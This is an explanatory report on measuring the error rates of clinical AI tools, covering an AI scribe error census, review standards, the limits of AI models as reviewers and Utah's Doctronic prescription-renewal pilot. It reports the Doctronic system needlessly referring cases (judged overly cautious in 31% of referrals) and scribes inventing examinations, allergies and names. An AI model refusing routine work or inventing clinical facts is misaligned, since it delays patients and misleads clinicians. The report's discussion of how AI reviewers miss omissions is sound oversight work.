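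A note that a doctor wrote unaided is a poor substitute for the recording when checking a scribe's output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some were omissions that are acceptable in a concise note. In other cases, the clinician had told the patient "I think" but written down a definite diagnosis. A reviewer who treated that note as the truth would mark a scribe wrong for correctly recording the doubt.

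The reviewer also needs the whole note, because a fact that is absent from one section may appear in another. In one check for *One note in three*, a physician judged whether ten facts were really missing, but eight of the items showed only the relevant part of the note. The physician declined to answer two of the ten for this reason.

For systems that work from health records, the reviewer needs the record as it stood when the software ran. Coded entries alone may not be enough. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, hoped to use the codes that British practices enter after a medication review. Medicines changed in the three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Because the codes barely predicted whether medicines would change, the researchers asked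 a clinician to read each record.

### A census of three AI scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published what they call a census of errors by three unnamed commercial scribes. All three wrote notes for the same 142 consultations, none of which came from live care. In 57, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565 notes.

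The authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They did not use the company's products to measure the errors, and they published their prompts and findings but not the scribes' notes.

AI models did almost all the reviewing. One model checked each note against the transcript 12 times. It looked for a particular kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, in 11 of those checks and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Two models from different developers then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each of these. A possible error counted as verified if both upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model upheld it.

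The panel verified 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes, so 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). One note halved a patient's paracetamol dose, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes had no patient records, and a scribe connected to a hospital's records might not invent names. If invented identities and dates are excluded, 24.8% of notes contained a verified failure.

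Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. Either nearly all the items were real errors in the notes, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. Under either explanation, the panel seems to have applied a stricter standard than a doctor would.

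### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues measured how much the review standard mattered. They had one of the two reviewing models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, keeping the evidence and settings the same and changing only the review instruction. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and to reject it when uncertain. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

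| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction raised the share of candidate errors that were verified from 9.3% to 79.0%, and every candidate verified under the strict instruction was also verified under the lenient one. Replacing the first model with the second under the same strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. By comparison, the share of notes with a verified error ranged from 21% to 42% across the three scribes, and part of that range may be because one scribe worked from transcripts and the others from audio.

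None of the four rows gives the true error rate. The 31.3% figure is the share of notes with an error that AI reviewers upheld after trying hard to reject it. A supplier using a different review standard could honestly report 10% or 90% for the same notes. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's research team that cut the share of its own notes flagged for unsupported content from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting reasonable clinical inferences. NHS England asks organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no agreed standard for measuring it. A hospital should therefore ask for the supplier's review standard along with the rate, and apply that standard to some of its own notes before comparing its rate with the supplier's.

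The same applies to one hospital over time. If the illustrative hospital tightens its standard in June, the error rate will fall that month even if the scribe performs no better. The hospital can separate the effect of the new standard from a change in the scribe by having reviewers judge some of May's notes again under the new standard.

A standard that counts very minor flaws as errors also makes a poor monitoring signal. If 96.5% of notes already count as faulty, the rate can barely rise when the scribe gets worse. But counting only the most serious flaws leaves out errors that a doctor would want to know about. Clinical significance is the sensible threshold for a hospital that wants to protect patients, so the standard must define which errors could change care.

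### Writing the standard

Most of the disagreement concerns a few recurring questions, which the hospital can settle in advance. The rules in the table are suggestions for the illustrative hospital, and the evidence comes from the census.

| Question | Possible rule | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fact under the wrong heading count as an error? | Yes, if someone reading only the right section could make a harmful decision | The strict instruction upheld 4.3% of such candidates and the lenient one 88.5% |
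| Is a fact missing if it appears elsewhere in the note? | Treat it as misplaced, not missing | This was the reason for 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined |
| Which missing facts count? | Allergies, medicines, warning symptoms, diagnoses and agreed plans | Every note leaves something out |
| May the scribe fill a gap when the recording is unclear? | No, it should leave the gap visible | One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible |
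| May a plan appear as something already done? | No | Notes recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had yet to book it |
| How should reviewers count a repeated error? | Count the note once in the error rate, and list distinct errors separately | The 618 findings came from about 265 distinct errors by one method of grouping |

The hospital should test a draft of the standard before relying on it. Three or four reviewers can apply it separately to the same 30 notes, compare their decisions, and add each disputed case to the standard as a worked example. A general quality score is not a good alternative. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes on a widely used scale, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

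### Grading by possible harm

Reviewers should grade an error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In the census, an error was "critical" if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, "supporting" if it made the record worse without changing what happened next, and "peripheral" if it had no plausible consequence. Only critical errors would count as clinically significant at the illustrative hospital.

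Written definitions make grading more consistent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of consistency, is 0 if two reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues report a kappa of 0.18 for two AI models that graded the importance of clinical facts without a rubric, and 0.66 for two models that used one. The comparison is imperfect because the models and the facts also differed.

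The two clinicians who checked the census graded 32 errors between them. They matched the published grade on 25 and were one step away on the other seven. The physician author's four disagreements were all higher than the published grade, and the outside clinician's three were all lower. A one-step difference between critical and supporting determines whether the hospital counts the error at all, so errors near that line most need a second grader.

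The likelihood of harm matters as well as its severity. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, rates the two separately. An invented aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain could be fatal, and the next doctor may well act on it. A wrong middle name could also lead to a serious mix-up, but it rarely will. Multiplying the two ratings into one score would hide this difference, so it is better to record both. The reviewer should also grade the error before learning what happened to the patient, since a bad outcome makes an earlier mistake look worse.

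### When is a medication review correct?

The NHS study by Normand and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on the definition of "correct". They gave a language model the coded records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to identify medication problems and propose what to do about them. The test was retrospective, so the answers did not affect anyone's care. A clinician judged that 206 of the patients had a problem that needed action.

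| Definition of a correct output | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a patient who has a problem | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Also identifies every problem and invents none | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| Also proposes the right action | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| Gets everything right, including patients with no problem | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

The same outputs therefore score 100% or 46.9%, and which score matters depends on how the outputs are used. If the software only tells a pharmacist whose record to open, the relevant figures are the first row and the 12 false alarms among the 71 patients who had no problem. If a busy doctor is likely to accept the proposed action, the third row is the relevant one.

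Some of the failures would pass a review based only on guidelines. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which might be right for a younger patient, but the clinician judged it inappropriate for her. In another case, the model treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, although no single tablet gives the intended dose of 3.75 mg. Reviewers need to know the patient group and local prescribing habits to recognise these errors.

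The researchers judged that, if nobody had checked the recommendations, about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm, and one could have caused severe harm. The scores are probably out of date, because they come from an open model from August 2025 and stronger models now exist. Different definitions of a wrong output will still give different scores for any system that can be partly right.

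### Who reviews, and what they should not know

The treating clinician may remember things that no microphone recorded, such as a rash or a silent examination. But she has already signed the note, so she is partly responsible for any errors in it, and she may have forgotten the visit by the time of the review. The doctors in the UC Davis scribe pilot rated drafts of their own notes, which probably led to an undercount of errors.

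An independent reviewer has less reason to be generous than the treating doctor, but can judge only what is on the recording. For example, the signed note might say "abdomen soft" when nobody said so aloud. If the phrase is also in the scribe's first draft, the software invented it, even if it is true. If it is only in the signed note, the doctor probably added it after examining the patient. It is best for an independent clinician to review the note and then ask the treating doctor factual questions, such as whether she examined the abdomen, without asking whether the note was good enough.

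Reviewers should judge each case before seeing anyone else's verdict, including the software's. In the NHS study, the clinician could see the model's conclusions while reading each record. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect of this by running the model ten times on the same patients. A clinician who judged independently should agree with a repeat run about as often as with the original. The clinician agreed with the original on whether there was a problem for 95.7% of patients, but the expected agreement with a repeat run was only 87.8%. The gap suggests that seeing the model's conclusions influenced the clinician.

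Paired review of drafts and signed notes has a similar problem. A reviewer who sees the doctor's corrections first can easily find the errors the doctor caught, but the errors the doctor missed remain as hard to find as before. At the illustrative hospital, such a reviewer might find all 160 corrected errors but only half of the other 40, so doctors would appear to catch 89% of errors instead of 80%. The reviewer should finish judging the draft before opening the signed note.

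When the hospital compares two versions of the scribe, it should hide the version number from reviewers and mix the notes together. It can also include a few notes with planted errors, and a few known to be correct, to check whether reviewers are reading carefully or simply approving what they see.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Even careful reviewers miss some errors and flag some good drafts. Suppose that the reviewers at the illustrative hospital flag 80% of faulty drafts (their sensitivity) and pass 98% of good ones (their specificity). If they read all 10,000 drafts, they would flag 160 of the 200 faulty ones and 196 of the 9,800 good ones, for a total of 356. The hospital would report an error rate of 3.6% when the true rate is 2%.

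In general,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78 = 0.02, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for use in epidemiology in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI reviewers.

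The correction works only if the hospital knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, and when errors are rare it must know the specificity very precisely. If the hospital assumed a specificity of 98% but the true value were 97%, the formula would give an error rate of 3.3% instead of the true rate of 2%. If the true specificity were 99%, the formula would give 0.7%. To measure a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point, reviewers would have to judge about 750 notes already known to be correct. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so the hospital would need nearly three times as many sampled notes to get the same precision as with perfect reviewers.

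*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, and that comparing two systems using the same values for both can be misleading. Suppose an update to the scribe leaves the true error rate at 2% but makes the errors subtler, so reviewers now catch only 60% of them. If the hospital still assumes 80%, the corrected rate will fall to 1.5% and the update will look like an improvement.

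### A second reviewer

Doctors often disagree about the same output. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, on a scale much like kappa's.

Raw agreement can hide this problem when errors are rare. Two reviewers with the sensitivity and specificity above would agree on about 95.5% of the hospital's notes, which sounds excellent. But most of that agreement is on notes that are plainly fine. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

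kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The agreement expected by chance here is 93.1%, so kappa is only about 0.35. Fewer than a quarter of the notes flagged by at least one reviewer are flagged by both.

The hospital then needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 notes, 200 of them faulty, if the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

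| A note counts as faulty if | Faulty notes counted | Good notes counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer flags it | 160 | 196 | 3.6% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 192 | 388 | 5.8% |
| Both reviewers flag it | 128 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Both flag it, or they disagree and a third flags it | 179 | 12 | 1.9% |

The last rule gives an estimate close to the true rate without any formula, and the third reviewer reads only about 13 notes in a sample of 300. In practice the result will be less accurate, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they did when laboratories rechecked cervical smears. Most of the extra work is the second reading of every note, which takes another 50 hours a month.

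A less time-consuming plan is to have one clinician read all 300 notes and a second read the 11 or so that the first flagged, which takes about two hours. This removes nearly all the false alarms but doesn't catch errors that the first clinician missed, so the second should also read a random sample of the notes that the first one passed.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can review all 10,000 notes in a month, which no team of clinicians will do. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used language models to assess the output of other AI systems. Where measured, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks. According to the review, AI reviewers may also favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. It therefore makes sense to choose a reviewing model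 from a different developer than the scribe's, and to hide from it which system wrote the note.

AI reviewers of clinical notes are weakest at detecting omissions. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues took notes they had checked against transcripts and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. An AI reviewer then scored the intact and flawed versions separately, each time with the transcript. Across eight reviewer setups, the flawed version scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

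An omission leaves no text for the model reviewer to check, and telling it to look for missing information did not solve the problem. In one set-up, the reviewer given this added instruction flagged 40% of notes with an omission, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32% of intact notes, up from 9%.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version, which flags a note if any critical fact is missing, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. It cost about 45 cents a note. Another version, which does both steps in a single request, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, for about 5 cents a note. Both almost always missed the removal of a fact from its proper place when the note restated that fact elsewhere.

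These results come from notes with one planted flaw each. On 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the cheaper version flagged 85% of those with a verified omission, but also 44% of those where the census had found no error. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that the strict panel had rejected. After the researchers reset the cut-off, the method caught 32% with a 5% false-alarm rate. A hospital therefore has to set the cut-off using its own notes. Newer models may do better, and the hospital can test any candidate on notes after removing known facts from them.

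Human reviewers miss omissions too, but perhaps not more often than other errors. In Biro's simulation, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind of error. A reviewer with the recording should catch more.

An AI reviewer is still useful as a first filter. Suppose 100 of the 200 faulty drafts at the illustrative hospital have an omission, and the AI reviewer performs as well as the cheaper version did on the planted flaws. It would flag about 650 of the 10,000 drafts, including 37 with an omission. A clinician who read 300 flagged drafts would find about 17 omissions, compared with 3 in 300 drafts chosen at random.

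But the AI reviewer would also pass 63 drafts with an omission. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe systems in which AI checks automatically clear low-risk outputs and send the rest to clinicians. If nobody read the cleared drafts, the hospital would count 37 omissions a month instead of 100, and the count could fall after an update that made the scribe's omissions harder to detect. Clinicians should therefore read a random sample of the cleared drafts each month. A sample of 300 would contain about two omissions, and a few months of samples would show roughly how many the AI reviewer misses.

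The reviewing model is part of the review standard, since changing only that model doubled the share of notes judged faulty in the census. The hospital should record the model's version and exact instructions, and keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have agreed are faulty or sound. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the hospital can test the new one on that set before trusting the next month's error rate.

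## What sampled review has found that reports missed

The case for prospective sampling is that clinical AI systems make clinically significant errors at a measurable rate, that staff report only a few of them, and that planned review finds them whether or not anyone wants to report them. If all three claims are true, a hospital that relies on incident reports will think its AI system is much safer than it is. The evidence for low reporting is strong, although most of it predates AI. The error rates come from a few small pilots, which also show that planned review depends more on people's willingness than it seems to.

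### 356 notes at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes how 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the health system asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days. The physicians rated 356 drafts (4.7%), recording any errors and scoring the harm each could do if left uncorrected.

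| Type of error | Notes affected | Errors scored 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

A score of 4 or 5 meant a risk of serious harm. The 23 serious errors were in 19 notes, or 5.3% of those reviewed. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (22% against 11%). This is partly because the form defined an omission as anything missing that the physician would have put in the note, however minor.

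If the 356 notes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of serious errors would be about 3.4% to 8.2%. The best estimate would then be that about 400 of all 7,545 drafts had a serious error, or 13 per physician in two months, with a range of roughly 260 to 620 drafts. The true uncertainty is larger because notes by the same physician resemble each other. If the correlation between such notes were 0.05, the interval would widen to about 3% to 9%.

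The 5.3% also leaves out some errors that could change a patient's care. Physicians gave only a 3 to a draft that wrongly said a patient was taking methadone, and to another that added an instruction to increase a dose, contrary to the treatment plan. Both errors would be clinically significant under the illustrative hospital's definition. If all 36 errors that scored 3 were counted, as many as 55 notes, or 15%, could be affected.

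Reviewers can find a rate of this size and still judge the software favourably. The UC Davis team itself called the notes generally of high quality. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a similar conclusion at Kaiser Permanente, which reported that the drafts were largely accurate. Kaiser had analysed clinicians' feedback from a ten-week pilot before it deployed a scribe across 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Because a scribe writes so many drafts, it can be largely accurate and still produce hundreds of dangerous ones.

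### Who did the reviewing

The 356 notes were not a random sample. The 31 physicians were early adopters who had volunteered for the pilot, and each was asked to rate 20 drafts, for a total of 620. Most rated fewer despite repeated reminders, and the endocrinologist rated none, so more than two in five of the requested ratings were missing.

The missing ratings could bias the result in either direction. Doctors who skip the form on busy days may be leaving out the drafts that needed the most attention, while doctors annoyed by a bad draft may be more likely to fill it in. The result still depends partly on who chose to respond, which is a milder form of the weakness in passive reporting. A hospital can avoid this by using paid reviewers with time set aside for the work, and by publishing how many of the planned reviews they completed.

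The physicians also judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and mostly had no reason to doubt their memory. A symptom that the scribe left out and the doctor had forgotten would not count as an omission.

Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, so 356 forms at that pace would take less than four hours. This excludes reading the draft, which the physician had to do anyway before signing. An independent reviewer who took ten minutes for each note and its recording would have needed about 59 hours for the same sample. A hospital can sensibly use the short form to get a first estimate, then check it with a smaller number of independent reviews.

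UC Davis also obtained editing data from the supplier for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. If serious errors were as common in unedited drafts as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number may be lower, because a good draft needs less editing. But a doctor who rewrites the examination findings can still miss a wrong dose in the plan, so some edited notes probably contained serious errors too. The physicians rated only the drafts, so the pilot did not measure how many errors remained in the final notes.

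### Ratings on request and comments by choice

At UCSF, physicians could comment on any visit in the scribe's app and did so for 0.93% of visits. At UC Davis, the health system asked physicians for a rating, and they recorded a problem that lowered the quality score in about a third of the notes they reviewed. The ratio of these figures, about 3%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of flawed notes that physicians report, because the figures come from different health systems.

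The UCSF and UC Davis figures are not directly comparable. The two health systems have different doctors and patients, and the UCSF data cover 16 months, compared with two at UC Davis. The UC Davis form asked about specific kinds of error, while UCSF provided a blank box. Some of the UCSF comments had nothing to do with safety, and the UCSF scribe may have made fewer errors. But it would need to have made far fewer for 0.93% to be its error rate, because serious errors alone were nearly six times as common in the UC Davis sample as comments of any kind were at UCSF.

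A hospital with a feedback box could measure how many flawed drafts go unreported. It would draw 300 visits at random, have reviewers check the drafts against the recordings, and count how many of the flawed drafts had received a comment. At UCSF's rate, about three of the 300 visits would have a comment. Even if all three comments concerned real errors, the hospital could compare that count directly with the number of errors its reviewers found.

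### Reports and planned review of the same patients

*Comparison of methods for detecting medication errors in 36 hospitals and skilled-nursing facilities* (Flynn, Barker and colleagues, 2002) compared three ways to find mistakes in giving medicines. For 2,556 doses, nurses and pharmacy technicians watched a colleague give the medicine, read the patient's chart, and searched the incident reports. An expert pharmacist confirmed 457 errors. Observation had detected 300 of these, chart review 17, and incident reports one.

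Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three methods of finding adverse events in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. In trigger-based review, a reviewer searches a patient's record for signs of possible harm, such as a dose of an antidote, and investigates any that appear. A physician then checks whether the patient was harmed. In the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals, this method found 354 adverse events. An automated search of billing codes found 35, and voluntary reports contained four.

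The table puts these results beside those of Westbrook and colleagues, who audited prescribing in Sydney.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Total | In incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Errors in giving medicines | 457 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Classen and colleagues | Adverse events | 393 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Clinically important prescribing errors | 539 | 7 (1.3%) |

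The studies took place in different hospitals and counted different things, but in each one, reports captured about 1% of the total or less. Doctors at the illustrative hospital report a larger share, 2% of the scribe's errors. Staff were not always at fault for a missing report. Flynn and colleagues counted any departure from the prescriber's order, including harmless ones, and some of the injuries in the study by Classen and colleagues were complications that staff would not normally report. Even so, the reports were a poor measure of how often things went wrong.

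Planned reviews can also miss most errors. In the study by Flynn and colleagues, chart reviewers found 17 errors and missed 96% of the total. A nurse who gives the wrong tablet by mistake will usually record that she gave the right one, so the chart looks correct. Someone who reviews an AI scribe's signed notes without the recordings has the same problem.

Trigger-based review would also do poorly with a scribe, for a different reason. It looks for traces of harm, and an error that a doctor corrects before signing leaves none. If a wrong dose in the record later injures a patient, a trigger may lead the reviewer to the injury but not to the scribe's error. The method can help a hospital measure total harm to patients, but it measures an AI system's errors poorly.

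### Both methods with one AI tool

Few researchers have collected incident reports and reviewed a sample of cases for the same AI system. The nearest example comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters during a visit and shows a yellow or red alert if it detects a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

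Over the ten weeks of the study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. That difference is well within chance, so the reports do not contradict the review, but someone who had only the reports would have seen slightly more trouble with the tool. There were far too few reports to detect the improvement that the sampled visits showed clearly.

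The reports helped explain individual cases. Reviewers examined all 12 and found none in which an AI Consult suggestion had created a new risk. In three, though, AI Consult had issued alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or followed them. In one of these, it had repeatedly advised rechecking the patient's breathing and giving oxygen.

The sampled review in the Penda study measured mistakes by clinicians, which the tool was supposed to prevent. The comparison reveals little about how often the tool's own advice was wrong, so the study only partly tests whether reports miss an AI system's errors.

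### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing an AI system that is eventually meant to act without a doctor checking each case. Doctronic, a health technology start-up, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves who they are and photographs the label of their medicine, and the system checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If all seems well, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

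The state waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot, which began in January 2026, on condition that physicians review the system's decisions in three phases. Published accounts differ on the later phases. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and that the company would then sample 10% at random (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase and samples at random in the third.

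The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Cases | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
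| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since changed the rule for entering phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved it. This explains why the company mentions categories. The office lists no change to the amount of review in phase two, so physicians must still check every renewal in that phase, and the 10% figure belongs to phase three. It is less clear whether the 1,000 retrospective reviews now also apply to each group separately.

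Counting by group is an improvement. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals (an invented figure), the first 250 cases would include about ten of them, and ten error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. With 250 error-free blood thinner renewals, the upper limit falls to about 1.2%.

The sampling in phase three could miss unsafe renewals if they are rare. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of these were unsafe, a random 5% sample would miss all ten unsafe renewals in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. The agreement calls for "a structured sampling approach" without specifying how to choose the renewals, although the state has since described the sampling as random. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation, but AI reviewers are poor at noticing what a conversation left out.

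### What 91% agreement measures

The state published its first results after five months, all in phase one. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

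Before the launch, Doctronic had advertised 99.2% agreement with clinicians. That figure came from a company study of treatment plans for 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals, so the lower number does not mean that the system got worse. The difference shows why a hospital or a state should measure agreement on the task the software will perform.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved about six of the remaining nine. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83.

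Some disagreement is normal. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The 9% disagreement rate mixes unsafe recommendations with ordinary differences in how cautious doctors are, so it should not be read as an error rate. The sample was also small. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from 84% to 95%.

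A more serious limitation is that the physicians, who worked for Doctronic, judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the physician would see nothing wrong and approve the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records can show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug, and that a full health record might reveal this. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but not requiring it. The office argues that many ordinary renewals also go through without a full record, and that a strict rule would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. That may be a good reason to allow such renewals, but a reviewer without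 the record still cannot tell which ones were wrong. The state could obtain the full records of a random sample of consenting patients and have an outside physician judge their renewals again.

The review found unnecessary referrals, an error that would probably never appear in an incident report because a patient who waits unnecessarily for a doctor has little reason to think the software made a mistake. Physicians judged the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, or nearly 9% of all requests. They could find these cases because the agreement requires figures on how often physicians agree with the system's refusals as well as its approvals. The state said it welcomed the caution in a new system, while Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the 91% will no longer apply, because the additional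 approvals will come from cases the system now passes to physicians as doubtful.

About three months into the same pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were already disagreeing with some of the system's decisions in that period, and Doctronic rated the risk in those cases from none to minor-to-moderate. Planned review therefore found problems that incident reports did not show, but this is a weak example. A physician checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so a bad recommendation had little chance of causing a serious incident. The absence of reports will be more meaningful in phase two, when patients can receive a drug before anyone has reviewed the decision.

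### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether new problems have arisen. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

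The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it fell short of its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalated cases as data came in.

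The reply is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because in phase one the system could not send a renewal to a pharmacy by itself. It is a weaker answer to the board's clinical argument. An outdated treatment often looks fine in a single conversation, so a physician who reads only that conversation can easily miss it. Even perfect agreement in phase one therefore cannot establish that later renewals will be safe without a doctor.

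Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists the agreement rate among its benchmarks but doesn't set a minimum. In a similar pilot with Legion Health, which covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short. The pilots are not strictly comparable, since Doctronic's covers many more conditions, but the contrast makes it harder to defend the lack of a minimum for Doctronic.

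Outside criticism has improved the pilot's oversight. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March commentary in JAMA Health Forum that objected to the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state published results in May and has since begun an independent review. It also formed a working group with the licensing board.

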